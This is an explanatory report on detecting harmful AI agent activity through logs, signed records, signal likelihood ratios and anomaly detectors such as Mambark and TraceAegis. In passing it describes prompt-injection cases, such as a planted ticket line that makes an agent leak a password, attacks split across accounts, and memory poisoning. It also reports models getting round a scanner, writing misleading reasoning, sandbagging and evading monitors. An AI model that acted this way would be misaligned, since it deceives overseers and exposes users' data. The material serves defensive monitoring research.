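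Digital signatures offer a related protection. The sender computes a signature from the text with a secret key, and others can check it without having that key. An intruder who changes the text can't produce a matching signature. The October 19, 2026 update of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now signs all its internal token traffic, and that this has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The project behind the signing now has a prototype that runs on live model traffic. Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because the old name, "provable inference", suggested a narrower approach than the company believes it needs.

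Finding one harmless fault is weak evidence for the check, but it shows that the check can detect a real discrepancy in working systems, which a laboratory demonstration would not. It doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who had stolen the signing key or controlled the machine before signing. The scheme also protects only the text that a model receives and produces, so a tool could still do something other than what the model requested, even if the signed request was genuine.

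### Reasoning that misstates why an agent acted

A record can be false even if no one has tampered with it. For example, OpenTelemetry has a field for the company that supplies the model. The recording software fills it in to the best of its knowledge, but the entry may be wrong if the request passed through an intermediary. An examiner can correct this kind of error by checking other records, but a false account of why the agent acted is much harder to correct.

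Suppose the maintenance agent writes, "The tests need the database password," and then opens the credentials file because a line in the ticket told it to. The hash chain and the signature would both be valid, because the log contains exactly what the model wrote and no event is missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their simulations, where a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning to hide its purpose.

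Developers have nonetheless found it useful to read a model's recorded chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. In OpenAI's case of the divided authentication token, the model wrote explicitly that it was getting round a scanner. It is unclear whether newer models' chains of thought will reveal as much.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on September 3, 2026, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides coded reasoning inside unrelated text. It takes this as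 a sign that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

These findings come largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are much stronger evidence of what Astra can do when told to than of what it does unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra could be behaving better, or its misbehaviour could be harder to spot, and a count of flags can't distinguish the two. The drop would be more reassuring if it also appeared in a measure that didn't use the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought.

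An examiner should therefore check any innocent explanation in an agent's stated reasoning against records that the model didn't write. If the maintenance agent claims that the tests need a password, for example, an auditor agent can open the tests and see whether they connect to a database. An admission of wrongdoing is valuable evidence, since a model is unlikely to invent one.

When a log doesn't include an agent's reasoning, software can try to reconstruct it. Watson, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues review, infers the likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. The result may help a programmer find a bug, but it is another model's inference. Wang and colleagues recommend that future records distinguish observations from inferences. Without that distinction, a security investigator could easily mistake a reconstructed motive for one the agent stated.

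### Retention, privacy and legal duties

A log with full contents is better evidence, but it puts more people's information at risk. This conflict is clearest in zero-retention contracts, under which a model's supplier agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. The customer can still keep a complete agent log if the tools run on its own machines. But nobody has a record across customers, so the supplier can't look back and find an attacker who spread one operation over 20 accounts. Anthropic has promised to publicly explain the reasoning for its data-retention project. Until it does, outsiders can't judge how far the company will limit the zero-retention contracts it now offers.

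An agent's logs also record information about the people who use it. A programmer's requests to a coding agent reveal working hours and mistakes, and may include a complaint about a manager. Anthropic's plan for central records expressly includes a search for concerning behaviour by human insiders, so it would deliberately monitor staff. In the EU, records about identifiable employees are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so an employer needs a lawful basis for collecting them and can't keep them longer than their purpose requires. Separate storage with its own access rules, which OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive contents, would also help protect employees' privacy. Colleagues could see that an agent ran, but only an investigator with a reason could read what the programmer had typed.

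The EU's AI Act, however, requires logs for high-risk systems. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* quotes Article 12, under which these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. MCP Blog (2026) summarizes the events as those relevant to risks or to modifications of the system, those needed to monitor the system after it goes on sale, and those needed to monitor its operation. It also gives a minimum retention period of six months, which comes from Articles 19 and 26.

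These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, there are now two dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
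| AI embedded in products that EU product-safety law regulates | August 2, 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (July 29, 2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Neither date would affect the maintenance agent, because repairing a sales report is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that screened job applicants would probably be covered. The quoted duty also concerns the ability to record events, not the protection of the record against an intruder. For most coding and office agents, then, the company will decide whether to record the contents of tool calls, where to keep the newest hash and how long to store the log.

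## Signals that could reveal a security problem

The third premise is that harmful activity leaves evidence in the log. An examiner looks for signals, which are measurable features of the log that are more common in harmful activity than in harmless activity. For example, opening a credentials file is a signal if runs that leak data do it more often than ordinary runs, even though many ordinary runs do it too.

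### How much a signal is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | harmful) / P(signal | harmless)

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful runs that show it divided by the share of harmless runs that show it. Suppose a company has 10 harmful runs, 6 of which contacted a new outside address, and 1,000 harmless runs, 20 of which did. The shares are 60% and 2%, so the ratio is 30. A ratio of 1 would mean the signal doesn't help tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

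The ratio multiplies the odds of harm. Across all the runs, the odds are 10 harmful to 1,000 harmless. Among runs that contacted a new address, the odds are 30 times higher, at 6 to 20, but harmless runs still outnumber harmful ones by more than three to one. A run that contacted no new address may also be harmful. 40% of the harmful runs and 98% of the harmless ones contacted none, so the ratio for such a run is about 0.4, which cuts the odds of harm by a little more than half.

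A reliable estimate of the ratio between a signal's detection rate and its false-positive rate requires many harmful and many harmless runs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded the system calls and network traffic of an agent and of every program it started, then applied fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no alert in 50 harmless runs. The measured ratio is therefore infinite for those four categories, but zero alerts in 50 runs is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of nearly 6%. Few companies have many harmful runs, so most measured ratios come from staged attacks.

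### Eight families of signals

| Family | Record needed | What it could reveal | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused calls and permission use | Each refusal and its reason; the agent's permissions at the time | Somebody testing what the agent can reach | An expired password |
| Volume and timing | The time of each call | Bulk copying; a runaway loop | A backlog of tickets after a weekend |
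| Order of actions | The sequence of calls in a trace | A skipped check; an extra step from an attacker | Two independent steps in swapped order |
| Data flow | What the agent read and sent, and where it sent it | A leak | A confidential report sent to the right customer |
| Identity and delegation | Which account acted, for whom and with which credential | A stolen credential; misuse of somebody else's authority | A new employee's first requests |
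| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient and text, in both agents' logs | An agent passing on planted instructions | An urgent but genuine handover |
| Mismatch between task and action | The assigned task, and each call with its arguments | Prompt injection; an agent pursuing another goal | A necessary step that nobody foresaw |
| Resource use | Computing time, text processed, requests for hardware | Unauthorized programs | An unusually large test |

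Some products already use the simpler kinds of signal. KavachOS's *Anomaly detection* describes an audit log scan that warns when more than 20% of an agent's recent calls were refused, or when the agent made more than 100 calls in an hour. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes alerts when an agent's hourly rate exceeds three times its own average, and when it uses a file path, web domain or tool for the first time. These thresholds are default settings and don't show how well the signals work.

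In the night run, tests for refusals and volume would find nothing, because the maintenance agent made only six calls and none was refused. A test for first use would flag the agent's use of both the credentials file and the outside address but, like Anderson's test for new sets of files, it would also flag nearly all the other runs.

Microsoft documents signals for agents with accounts in Entra, its identity service. These signals include access to an unfamiliar resource, a jump in sign-ins, a failed attempt to access a resource the agent isn't allowed to use, and a sign-in on behalf of a user whose account looks compromised. The last signal can reveal an impostor even when the agent behaves as usual.

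An investigator can trace authority from a person to an action only if records connect the two. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a tool call to its session, the agent's plan and a capability token (a credential that grants a specific right). With such entries, an investigator could find the calls that used a certain token after the plan changed.

Checking the order of an agent's actions requires less detail than checking their contents. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent normally looks up the symptoms before it chooses a department, so a choice without a lookup is suspicious. But it may send a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, and a detector that allowed only one order would flag harmless runs. A run can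 also follow the usual order and still make no sense, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Detecting that error requires the contents of the calls.

Data flow is a more specific signal than the order of actions alone. One of the sequence rules used by Zhang and colleagues selects an action for review if the agent has received sensitive data and is about to send data out. With an LLM auditor as the final judge, their tuned system flagged 72.8% of unsafe runs and 5.9% of safe ones, a ratio of about 12. These figures measure all the rules and the auditor together, so they don't show how well the data-flow rule works by itself. The rule also can't establish that the agent sent out the same data it had read. To establish that, an examiner needs the contents of both calls or labels that follow the data through the run.

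There is less evidence for signals in messages and resource use. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that a compromised agent may send suspicious messages to other agents while its routine output still looks plausible. For an agent that runs on its own machines, practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested looking for spikes in GPU use and unauthorized hardware requests. For an agent that reaches its model over the internet, one engineer would look for a drop in saved work alongside a continuous spike in code execution. These are informed opinions, and nobody has given a ratio for them.

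### Why signals about people work less well for agents

Security teams have long looked for activity at odd hours or in high volume to find stolen accounts. Odd hours mean little for the maintenance agent, which works whenever a ticket arrives. High volume can also be legitimate. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Exabeam, points out that an agent may have good reason to contact dozens of services within seconds.

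Time of day is less informative for an agent that works around the clock than for an employee with office hours. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of activity at a given time during an attack by its probability during harmless use. The employee rarely logs in between midnight and 3 am, so the ratio for a login then can be large. If the maintenance agent works evenly around the clock, an eighth of its harmless runs fall in those three hours. A planted ticket that could arrive at any time has the same one-in-eight chance of arriving then, so the ratio is 1. KavachOS reports off-hours activity only if somebody has declared working hours for the agent.

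*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that models of employees' habits produce far more false alarms than analysts can review, partly because habits shift and partly because unusual work can't be interpreted without knowing the person's role and current task. An agent's current task is usually written down, while an employee's often isn't.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) uses tool calls that don't fit the user's request as a signal. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model uses the request and the list of available tools to list which tools the task should need, with what arguments and sometimes in what order. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan. In one example, a user asks who is coming to a networking event, and a line planted in the calendar entry tells the agent to send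 an email. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the email doesn't match it.

Shavit compared this check with two detectors that used the frequency of each tool, the variety of its arguments and the timing of calls. The test sessions imitated 12 users by combining logged runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. Each method flagged 5% of harmless calls. The table shows the share of harmful calls each method flagged, with the likelihood ratio in brackets.

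| Signal | Planted text hijacks the agent | Another person takes over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Call doesn't fit the task | 76% (15) | 5% (1.1) |
| Habits differ from the user's earlier sessions | 7% (1.4) | 24% (4.8) |
| Habits differ from earlier in the same session | 11% (2.3) | 12% (2.4) |

The strength of a signal therefore depends on the attack, so no single ratio describes it. The task check is useless against a takeover because the intruder's requests define a new task, and the agent's calls fit it. A change in habits is modest evidence of a takeover and very weak evidence of a hijack.

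The figure of 15 needs some caution because the logged agent used a GPT-4o model from May 2024. When Shavit tried a newer model, it obeyed the planted text in none of 20 runs, which left no hijacked calls to measure. Harmless mismatches are also common. In about 15% of harmless runs, the agent used a tool that the plan omitted. Ignoring calls that only looked something up in the user's own data removed many false alarms without letting any more attacks reach their harmful step, which was nearly always a change or an outgoing message.

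The check also depends on a task description that the attacker can't write. In the night run, the planted line is in ticket 4127, which is the maintenance agent's assignment, so a plan based on the whole ticket might include the web request. The same problem can affect *BekchiAI* (2026), a monitoring platform that compares the tools an agent intended to use with those it called. If the agent plans its tool use after reading the planted text, the intended and actual tools may match.

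A company can also rerun an agent on the same task, which it can hardly do with an employee. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each and summarized every run by its commands, files and network hosts. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task resembled each other more than a set of runs that included one from another task. A baseline for each type of task may therefore be much more precise than one for everything an agent does. But 18% of the tasks whose runs all passed their tests still included activity unrelated to the task, so an examiner can't treat all unrelated activity as an attack.

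### How the families match known risks

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, most with an example. Google Cloud's anomaly detection service has categories for four of the ten and another for resource exhaustion. Neither organisation assigns log signals to these risks, so the signals in the last column are inferences from what each risk would do to a log.

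| OWASP risk | Google's category | Most relevant signals |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | None of its own | Task mismatch; data flow |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Tool misuse | Order of actions; task mismatch |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Identity privilege abuse | Refused calls; identity and delegation |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | None | Data flow and task mismatch, once a poisoned component acts |
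| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | None | Task mismatch in system-level records; resource use |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | None | Data flow from one run to a later one |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | None | Messages; identity |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Agentic cascading failures | Volume; order of actions; messages |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | None | Few in the agent's log |
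| ASI10 Rogue agents | Rogue agents | Task mismatch; permission use |
| Not a separate entry | Resource exhaustion | Resource use; volume |

Google's categories are broader than their names suggest. For example, tool misuse includes indirect prompt injection, a common route to goal hijack. The categories describe what the service tries to detect, but not how often it succeeds.

Memory poisoning is hard to detect because the cause and the effect appear in different traces. Somebody may plant a false note in an agent's memory in March, and the agent may act on it in May. Trust exploitation is even harder to detect. If an agent gives a persuasive explanation and a person approves a harmful payment, the log shows an approved payment. The best available clue is a conflict between the agent's explanation and other records, and finding it takes an investigation.

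### Harm made only of permitted steps

Signals based on single actions miss harm when each action is acceptable on its own. *AGATE* (2026) describes attacks built from operations that can each be legitimate, such as reading a file, forwarding a message or installing a software library. Whether the combination is harmful depends only on the operations' order, arguments and authorization. Ordinary agents can produce such harm. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found harm from sequences of individually plausible actions at rates between 5.7% and 37.6%, depending on the model, with an average of 21.0%.

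A better record is enough to expose many of these combinations. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent violated the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs through a combination of steps that each passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that checked the steps in combination prevented every violation. To detect such violations, an auditor needs a running total of what the agent has disclosed, as well as the latest call.

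Pandey and colleagues also prove that no single trace, however detailed, can reveal one kind of violation. Their example is a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal which calendar slots are free but not why the others are busy. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free in each of two weeks. In one week, the owner has an ordinary meeting on Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, the owner has a confidential job interview on Wednesday, and the assistant offers Thursday. Either offer is fine alone, but together they show that the hidden reason affected the answer.

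Let D(t) be what the assistant may reveal about the calendar in run t, here the list of free slots. For any two runs t and t′ of the same task, the rule is:

if D(t) = D(t′), then disclosure(t) = disclosure(t′)

A single run can't break a rule that requires runs to agree with each other. A monitor that reads runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation of such a rule.

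Operators accept some false alarms from real monitors, so the proof does not rule out a signal that is merely more common in leaking runs. The obvious candidate is an offer that the assistant makes after reading why a slot is busy. This signal is weak because a monitor that flagged every such offer would also flag nearly all the harmless offers, and the ratio would be close to 1.

Comparing runs works better than checking each action alone. Nine language models almost always approved the individual actions of a constructed violation, but flagged it when given both runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Ordinary logs may not contain two weeks with the same free slots, so a company might have to rerun the assistant with different hidden reasons. It would need many reruns, because a language model's answers also vary by chance.

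### Harm spread over many agents

An attacker can also split a harmful job among several agents so that no single agent looks suspicious. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) that gives each sub-agent one harmless-looking request. The sub-agents' traces reveal the job only when read together. If the company runs the orchestrator, it can detect the job fairly easily by reading the orchestrator's own trace, which contains every request it sent.

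An attack is much harder to detect if the attacker runs the orchestrator and reaches the sub-agents through many separate accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a campaign against 30 targets in which the attackers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, small tasks such as "validate these credentials". Anthropic found the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

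Brown and colleagues then built an attack of this type. An LLM monitor that read one transcript at a time caught essentially every attack that stayed in a single context, but only about 20% of those distributed across contexts. At the same false alarm rate, the monitor's likelihood ratio therefore fell to about a fifth of its single-context value.

Their alternative groups similar transcripts from different accounts and examines a group once several of its members look mildly suspicious. It detected the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor. The signal is similarity between accounts, which can also have harmless causes, such as 40 students working on the same security exercise. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large, perhaps because more traffic contains more of these harmless similarities.

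## How statistical anomaly detection works on agent logs

The fourth premise is that an examiner can find evidence of harm without raising more false alarms than people can handle. An anomaly detector is meant to do this without a description of harm, so it can catch attacks that nobody has thought of.

### Five steps from records to a flag

The detector groups the records, encodes them, learns a baseline, scores new activity and compares each score with a threshold.

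Grouping largely decides what the detector can find. Some detectors judge each log entry alone, while others first collect entries into sessions, for example by process, time window or execution trace. As Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, point out, judging single entries shows exactly which entry caused the flag, while sessions preserve the connections between entries. Activity can be rare in three ways, and each needs a different grouping:

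- A rare event is unusual by itself, such as the maintenance agent's first contact with an outside address.
- A rare sequence consists of common events in an uncommon order. The maintenance agent runs tests and opens a change request nearly every night, but it hardly ever opens the change request first.
- A rare group pattern appears only across many events or runs. In a simulation by Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, one permitted tool for sending data went from 6% of an agent's calls to 38%, although no call broke a rule.

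A simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) suggests that a detector of group patterns could give earlier warning than a monitor that only counts prohibited actions. The detector compared the mix of an agent's actions with the expected mix and gave a median warning of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for the monitor. Both flagged at most 5% of clean episodes. But the simulation made the mix of harmless actions shift before the prohibited ones increased, so it provides little evidence about how the detector would perform on an attack that begins with the harmful act.

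Encoding turns each record into something a program can count or measure. A common method reduces entries to templates, such as "read file" followed by a blank for the path. Peng and colleagues warn that one template can cover both normal and anomalous entries. In the night run, "read file" would cover the credentials file as well as any harmless script. Keeping the full path creates the opposite problem, because nearly every run would look new. A company could instead sort files into classes such as "code" and "credentials", but then a person has already built some judgement about what is dangerous into the detector. The choice matters a good deal, and a review by Wang and colleagues found that methods that learn from earlier runs differ mainly in which signals they keep, not in how they analyse them.

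Once a detector has learned a baseline and scored new activity against it, a threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) set the threshold using only runs known to be good. If a company has 1,000 such runs and accepts false alarms on 1% of them, the threshold is the score that ten of them exceed. This controls the false-positive rate if later runs resemble the earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of bad runs. Naagarajan and Streif were looking for customer-service agents that had silently failed at their task, not for attacks. Raising the accepted false-positive rate from 5% to 20% increased the share of failures their combined detector caught from 58% to 71%.

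A company can also set two thresholds, one for reviewing an agent and a higher one for taking it out of service. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a score above the first threshold puts an agent under review, and a score must be more than 1.5 times that threshold to count as a hard flag.

### The score in bits

A natural anomaly score is the improbability of an event, given what came before it:

score = −log₂ P(event | earlier events)

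Scores are measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits. Because the scores are logarithmic, the score of a whole run is the sum of the scores of its steps.

The simplest baseline for this calculation is a transition model, which counts how often one kind of event follows another. The table applies a transition model to the maintenance agent, using invented probabilities. The encoding records that the agent read a file, but not which file.

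| Run | Step | Probability, given the step before | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Edit file, after reading the ticket | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | Run tests, after editing | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary | Open change request, after the tests | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| **Ordinary** | **Total** | | **1.57** |
| Night | Edit file, after reading the ticket | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Night | Read file, after editing | 0.1 | 3.32 |
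| Night | Contact outside address, after reading a file | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| Night | Run tests, after the outside contact | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Night | Open change request, after the tests | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| **Night** | **Total** | | **17.86** |

The ordinary run scores about 1.6 bits and the night run about 18. More than half of the difference comes from the outside connection, which scores about 10 bits.

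The agent had never contacted an outside address before, so a plain count would give that step a probability of zero and an infinite score. Designers avoid this by smoothing, which gives unseen events a small probability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which builds transition models from agent traces to study reliability, does so to keep plausible outcomes from getting a probability of zero. One common rule adds 1 to every count:

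P = (times this event followed + 1) / (all steps that followed + number of event types)

Suppose the log contains 990 steps that followed a file read, none of them an outside connection, and there are ten types of event. An outside connection then has a probability of 1/1,000, so the 10 bits depend on the amount of history as well as on the agent's behaviour. The same rule gives the next step a probability of 0.1, because the log has no record of what follows an outside connection and the model treats all ten types of event as equally likely.

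Adding up the scores of all the steps makes long runs look suspicious even when they are harmless. A harmless run of 25 steps, each with a probability of 0.6, would total 18.4 bits, slightly more than the night run. Averaging the scores can hide a single unusual step in a long run. Adding one 10-bit step to 199 steps that score 0.7 bits each raises the average only from 0.70 to 0.75. Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by its highest-scoring step, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step, but this method was best or joint best on only 3 of 13 data sets. On arithmetic tasks, where a wrong answer made several steps slightly abnormal, averaging the three highest scores generally worked better.

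### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Suppose the company moves its software libraries to a new server. The maintenance agent's first connection to that server is harmless, but it has the same probability as the leak, 0.001, so it also scores 10 bits.

Suppose the company has approved a messaging tool, and the agent uses it after one in five file reads. A planted instruction makes the agent send the database password through that tool after reading a file. This step has a probability of 0.2, so it scores only 2.3 bits. A threshold of 5 bits would flag the new server but miss the leaked password. Lowering the threshold to 2 bits would catch the leak, but it would also flag every run in which the agent read a file after editing one.

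Real agent traces also contain harmful steps that aren't rare. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimated a transition model from 285 traces, with each step labeled by risk level. Agents in a state of mild risk went straight to a violation on 13% of their next steps. A detector that scores steps by rarity would give those violations about 2.9 bits. *SafetyDrift* could estimate the danger because its traces had risk labels, which most companies lack.

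AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a score separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The two harmful steps in the examples above score 10 and 2.3 bits. Suppose we compare them with three harmless steps that score 10, 0.7 and 0.3 bits. Of the six possible pairs, the harmful step scores higher in four, the same in one and lower in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. That figure could look respectable in a comparison of detectors, but the best threshold for catching the password would still flag the new server.

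### What the baseline can remember

The transition model in the table is first-order, meaning that it uses only the previous event to predict the next one. If the maintenance agent read the credentials file, edited another file and then contacted the outside address, the model would score the connection only on how likely it is to follow an edit. A second-order model uses the last two events, but with ten types of event it has 900 free probabilities to estimate, compared with 90 for a first-order model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the two with the Akaike information criterion, which favors models that fit the data well but penalizes each extra parameter. A security team with a short log may therefore have to use the first-order model.

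Outlier models drop the order of steps altogether. They describe each run, or each hour, by a list of numbers such as the count of calls, the count of refusals and the amount of data sent. A simple version measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean and combines them. Naagarajan and Streif use the root mean square:

distance = √[(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d]

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the mean and d is the number of features. Adding features can make this kind of detector worse. If the night run were 1 standard deviation from the mean on two features and 7 on the amount of data sent, its distance would be 4.1. Adding 48 more features, each 1 standard deviation from its mean, would reduce the distance to 1.4, close to that of an ordinary run.

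Random Cut Forest, a more elaborate outlier model, repeatedly splits the data at random values. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. OpenSearch, a widely used search and analysis program, offers it for streams of measurements. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested it on 75 scenarios of logins to an ordinary computer, not on the actions of AI agents. Random Cut Forest missed 74.5% of the anomalous scenarios. Its overall accuracy of 49.3% implies that it flagged 13 of the 51 anomalous scenarios and none of the 24 normal ones. A lower threshold might therefore have caught more. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed only 11.8%, but it had the advantage of a written description of the behaviour and a list of cues.

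For agents, the choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of detection model. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. The classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so this isn't anomaly detection, but an anomaly detector would have to work with the same features. One classifier had an AUC of 0.64 with little more than tool names and response lengths. The AUC rose to 0.92 when Zavrak gave it numerical encodings of the text in the arguments and responses. It still caught only 37% of attacks that changed just the arguments, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and responses. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from a single model, so the classifier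 may partly have recognized that model's style.

### Next-event models and Mambark

A next-event language model computes the same score as a transition model but can take a much longer history into account. It estimates the probability of the next log record, as an ordinary language model does for the next piece of text, and gives improbable records high anomaly scores.

Mambark, from the monitoring company Datadog, is a recent example. According to Grislain, a scientist at the company, it has about 96.9 million parameters, which is tiny for a current language model. Datadog took a small open model and trained it on hundreds of billions of security events to predict the next event. Its software groups the events by entity, such as a user or machine, puts every event into a fixed set of fields and converts each field into an entry in a shared vocabulary. Mambark is a state-space model, so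 the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the history, whereas the computation for attention in a transformer, the usual design for language models, grows with the square of the length. Mambark can process tens of thousands of events at once, which could help it find an intrusion that unfolds slowly.

Grislain reports results on six public benchmarks, some as AUC and some as F1. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate in one figure, which is high only if both are high:

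F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

| Benchmark | Kind of record | Measure | Mambark | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | Supercomputer logs | F1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| BGL | Supercomputer logs | F1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic | F1 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| LANL Cyber1 | Logins and related events | AUC | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| HDFS | File-system logs | F1 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
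| CERT | Insider-threat data | AUC | 0.879 | 0.910 |

None of these datasets contains logs of AI agents. The CERT data come closest, because an insider, like a hijacked agent, misuses access that the company has granted. Mambark had its lowest AUC, 0.879, on the CERT data. This means it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. The earlier result of 0.910 came from an ensemble of several detectors trained without labels.

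Grislain describes the general method as needing no labels, but Datadog also briefly trained the model further for each data source, so the benchmark scores don't measure how well surprise works alone. On HDFS, Mambark's ranking was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.000 to three decimal places, but it still made errors at the chosen threshold, where its F1 was 0.941. Datadog has not released the model as a product, but is testing it with a small group of customers as a filter that passes the most surprising events to an AI agent.

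### Permitted paths and TraceAegis

Another type of detector keeps a list of previously observed execution paths and flags any path not on it, without assigning probabilities. TraceAegis, a system by Liu and colleagues, checks the order of an agent's tool calls this way and also uses a language model to judge their contents.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. For the hospital agent, the symptom lookup sits above the departments, which all share one level. It then splits each path into small units. A visit to both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department. A language model turns the units into rules, for example that knee pain or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics. TraceAegis then checks whether each unit in a new trace has appeared before. If all have, a language model checks whether the symptoms fit the rules.

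Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from the hospital agent, and the same number of each from an agent that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal traces followed a new path, and the other half followed a familiar path but had the wrong content. The table shows F1 scores for the two language models that worked best, first alone and then as part of TraceAegis.

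| Agent | Language model | Model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Hospital | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 |

The published figures imply that the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, and that these versions flagged about 3% to 8% of the normal traces. Most of the benefit came from the levels. When Liu and colleagues removed them in the hospital test, F1 fell to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B.

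TraceAegis detected new paths much more easily than wrong contents. On the purchasing agent, it found all 150 new paths with each of five language models, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar paths with wrong contents, depending on the model. The rules for matching contents are deliberately lenient, so one suitable item in a set of conditions is enough and the language model may ignore the rest. This prevents false alarms when a patient mentions an extra symptom, but it could also let an attacker add something harmful to a request that otherwise fits.

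In another test at a technology company, colleagues posing as attackers disrupted the sequence of steps followed by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one case, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies, or 94.3%. The paper calls this figure "accuracy", but it is a true-positive rate, and there is no matching false-positive rate for this test.

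All three agents follow a nearly fixed routine. The maintenance agent may edit, test and edit again as often as a ticket requires, so a list of its permitted paths would either be very long or allow almost anything.

### When the baseline no longer fits

A baseline can be wrong from the start if the company has too little history. If the log held only 90 earlier steps that followed a file read, instead of 990, the same smoothing rule would give the outside connection a probability of 1/100 and a score of 6.6 bits instead of 10. A short log will also lack some harmless events, and the detector will give them the same score as the leak.

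Naagarajan and Streif found that a baseline can work with few examples if the agent's job is narrow. Their main detector measures how far the model's internal activity lies from that in successful runs. Its AUC was 0.842 with a baseline of 21 successful runs and 0.803 with three. The AUC of another detector, which compared the text of the runs, fell from 0.857 to 0.776. The agents served simulated airline and retail customers through fixed sets of tools, so an agent with more varied work would probably need more examples.

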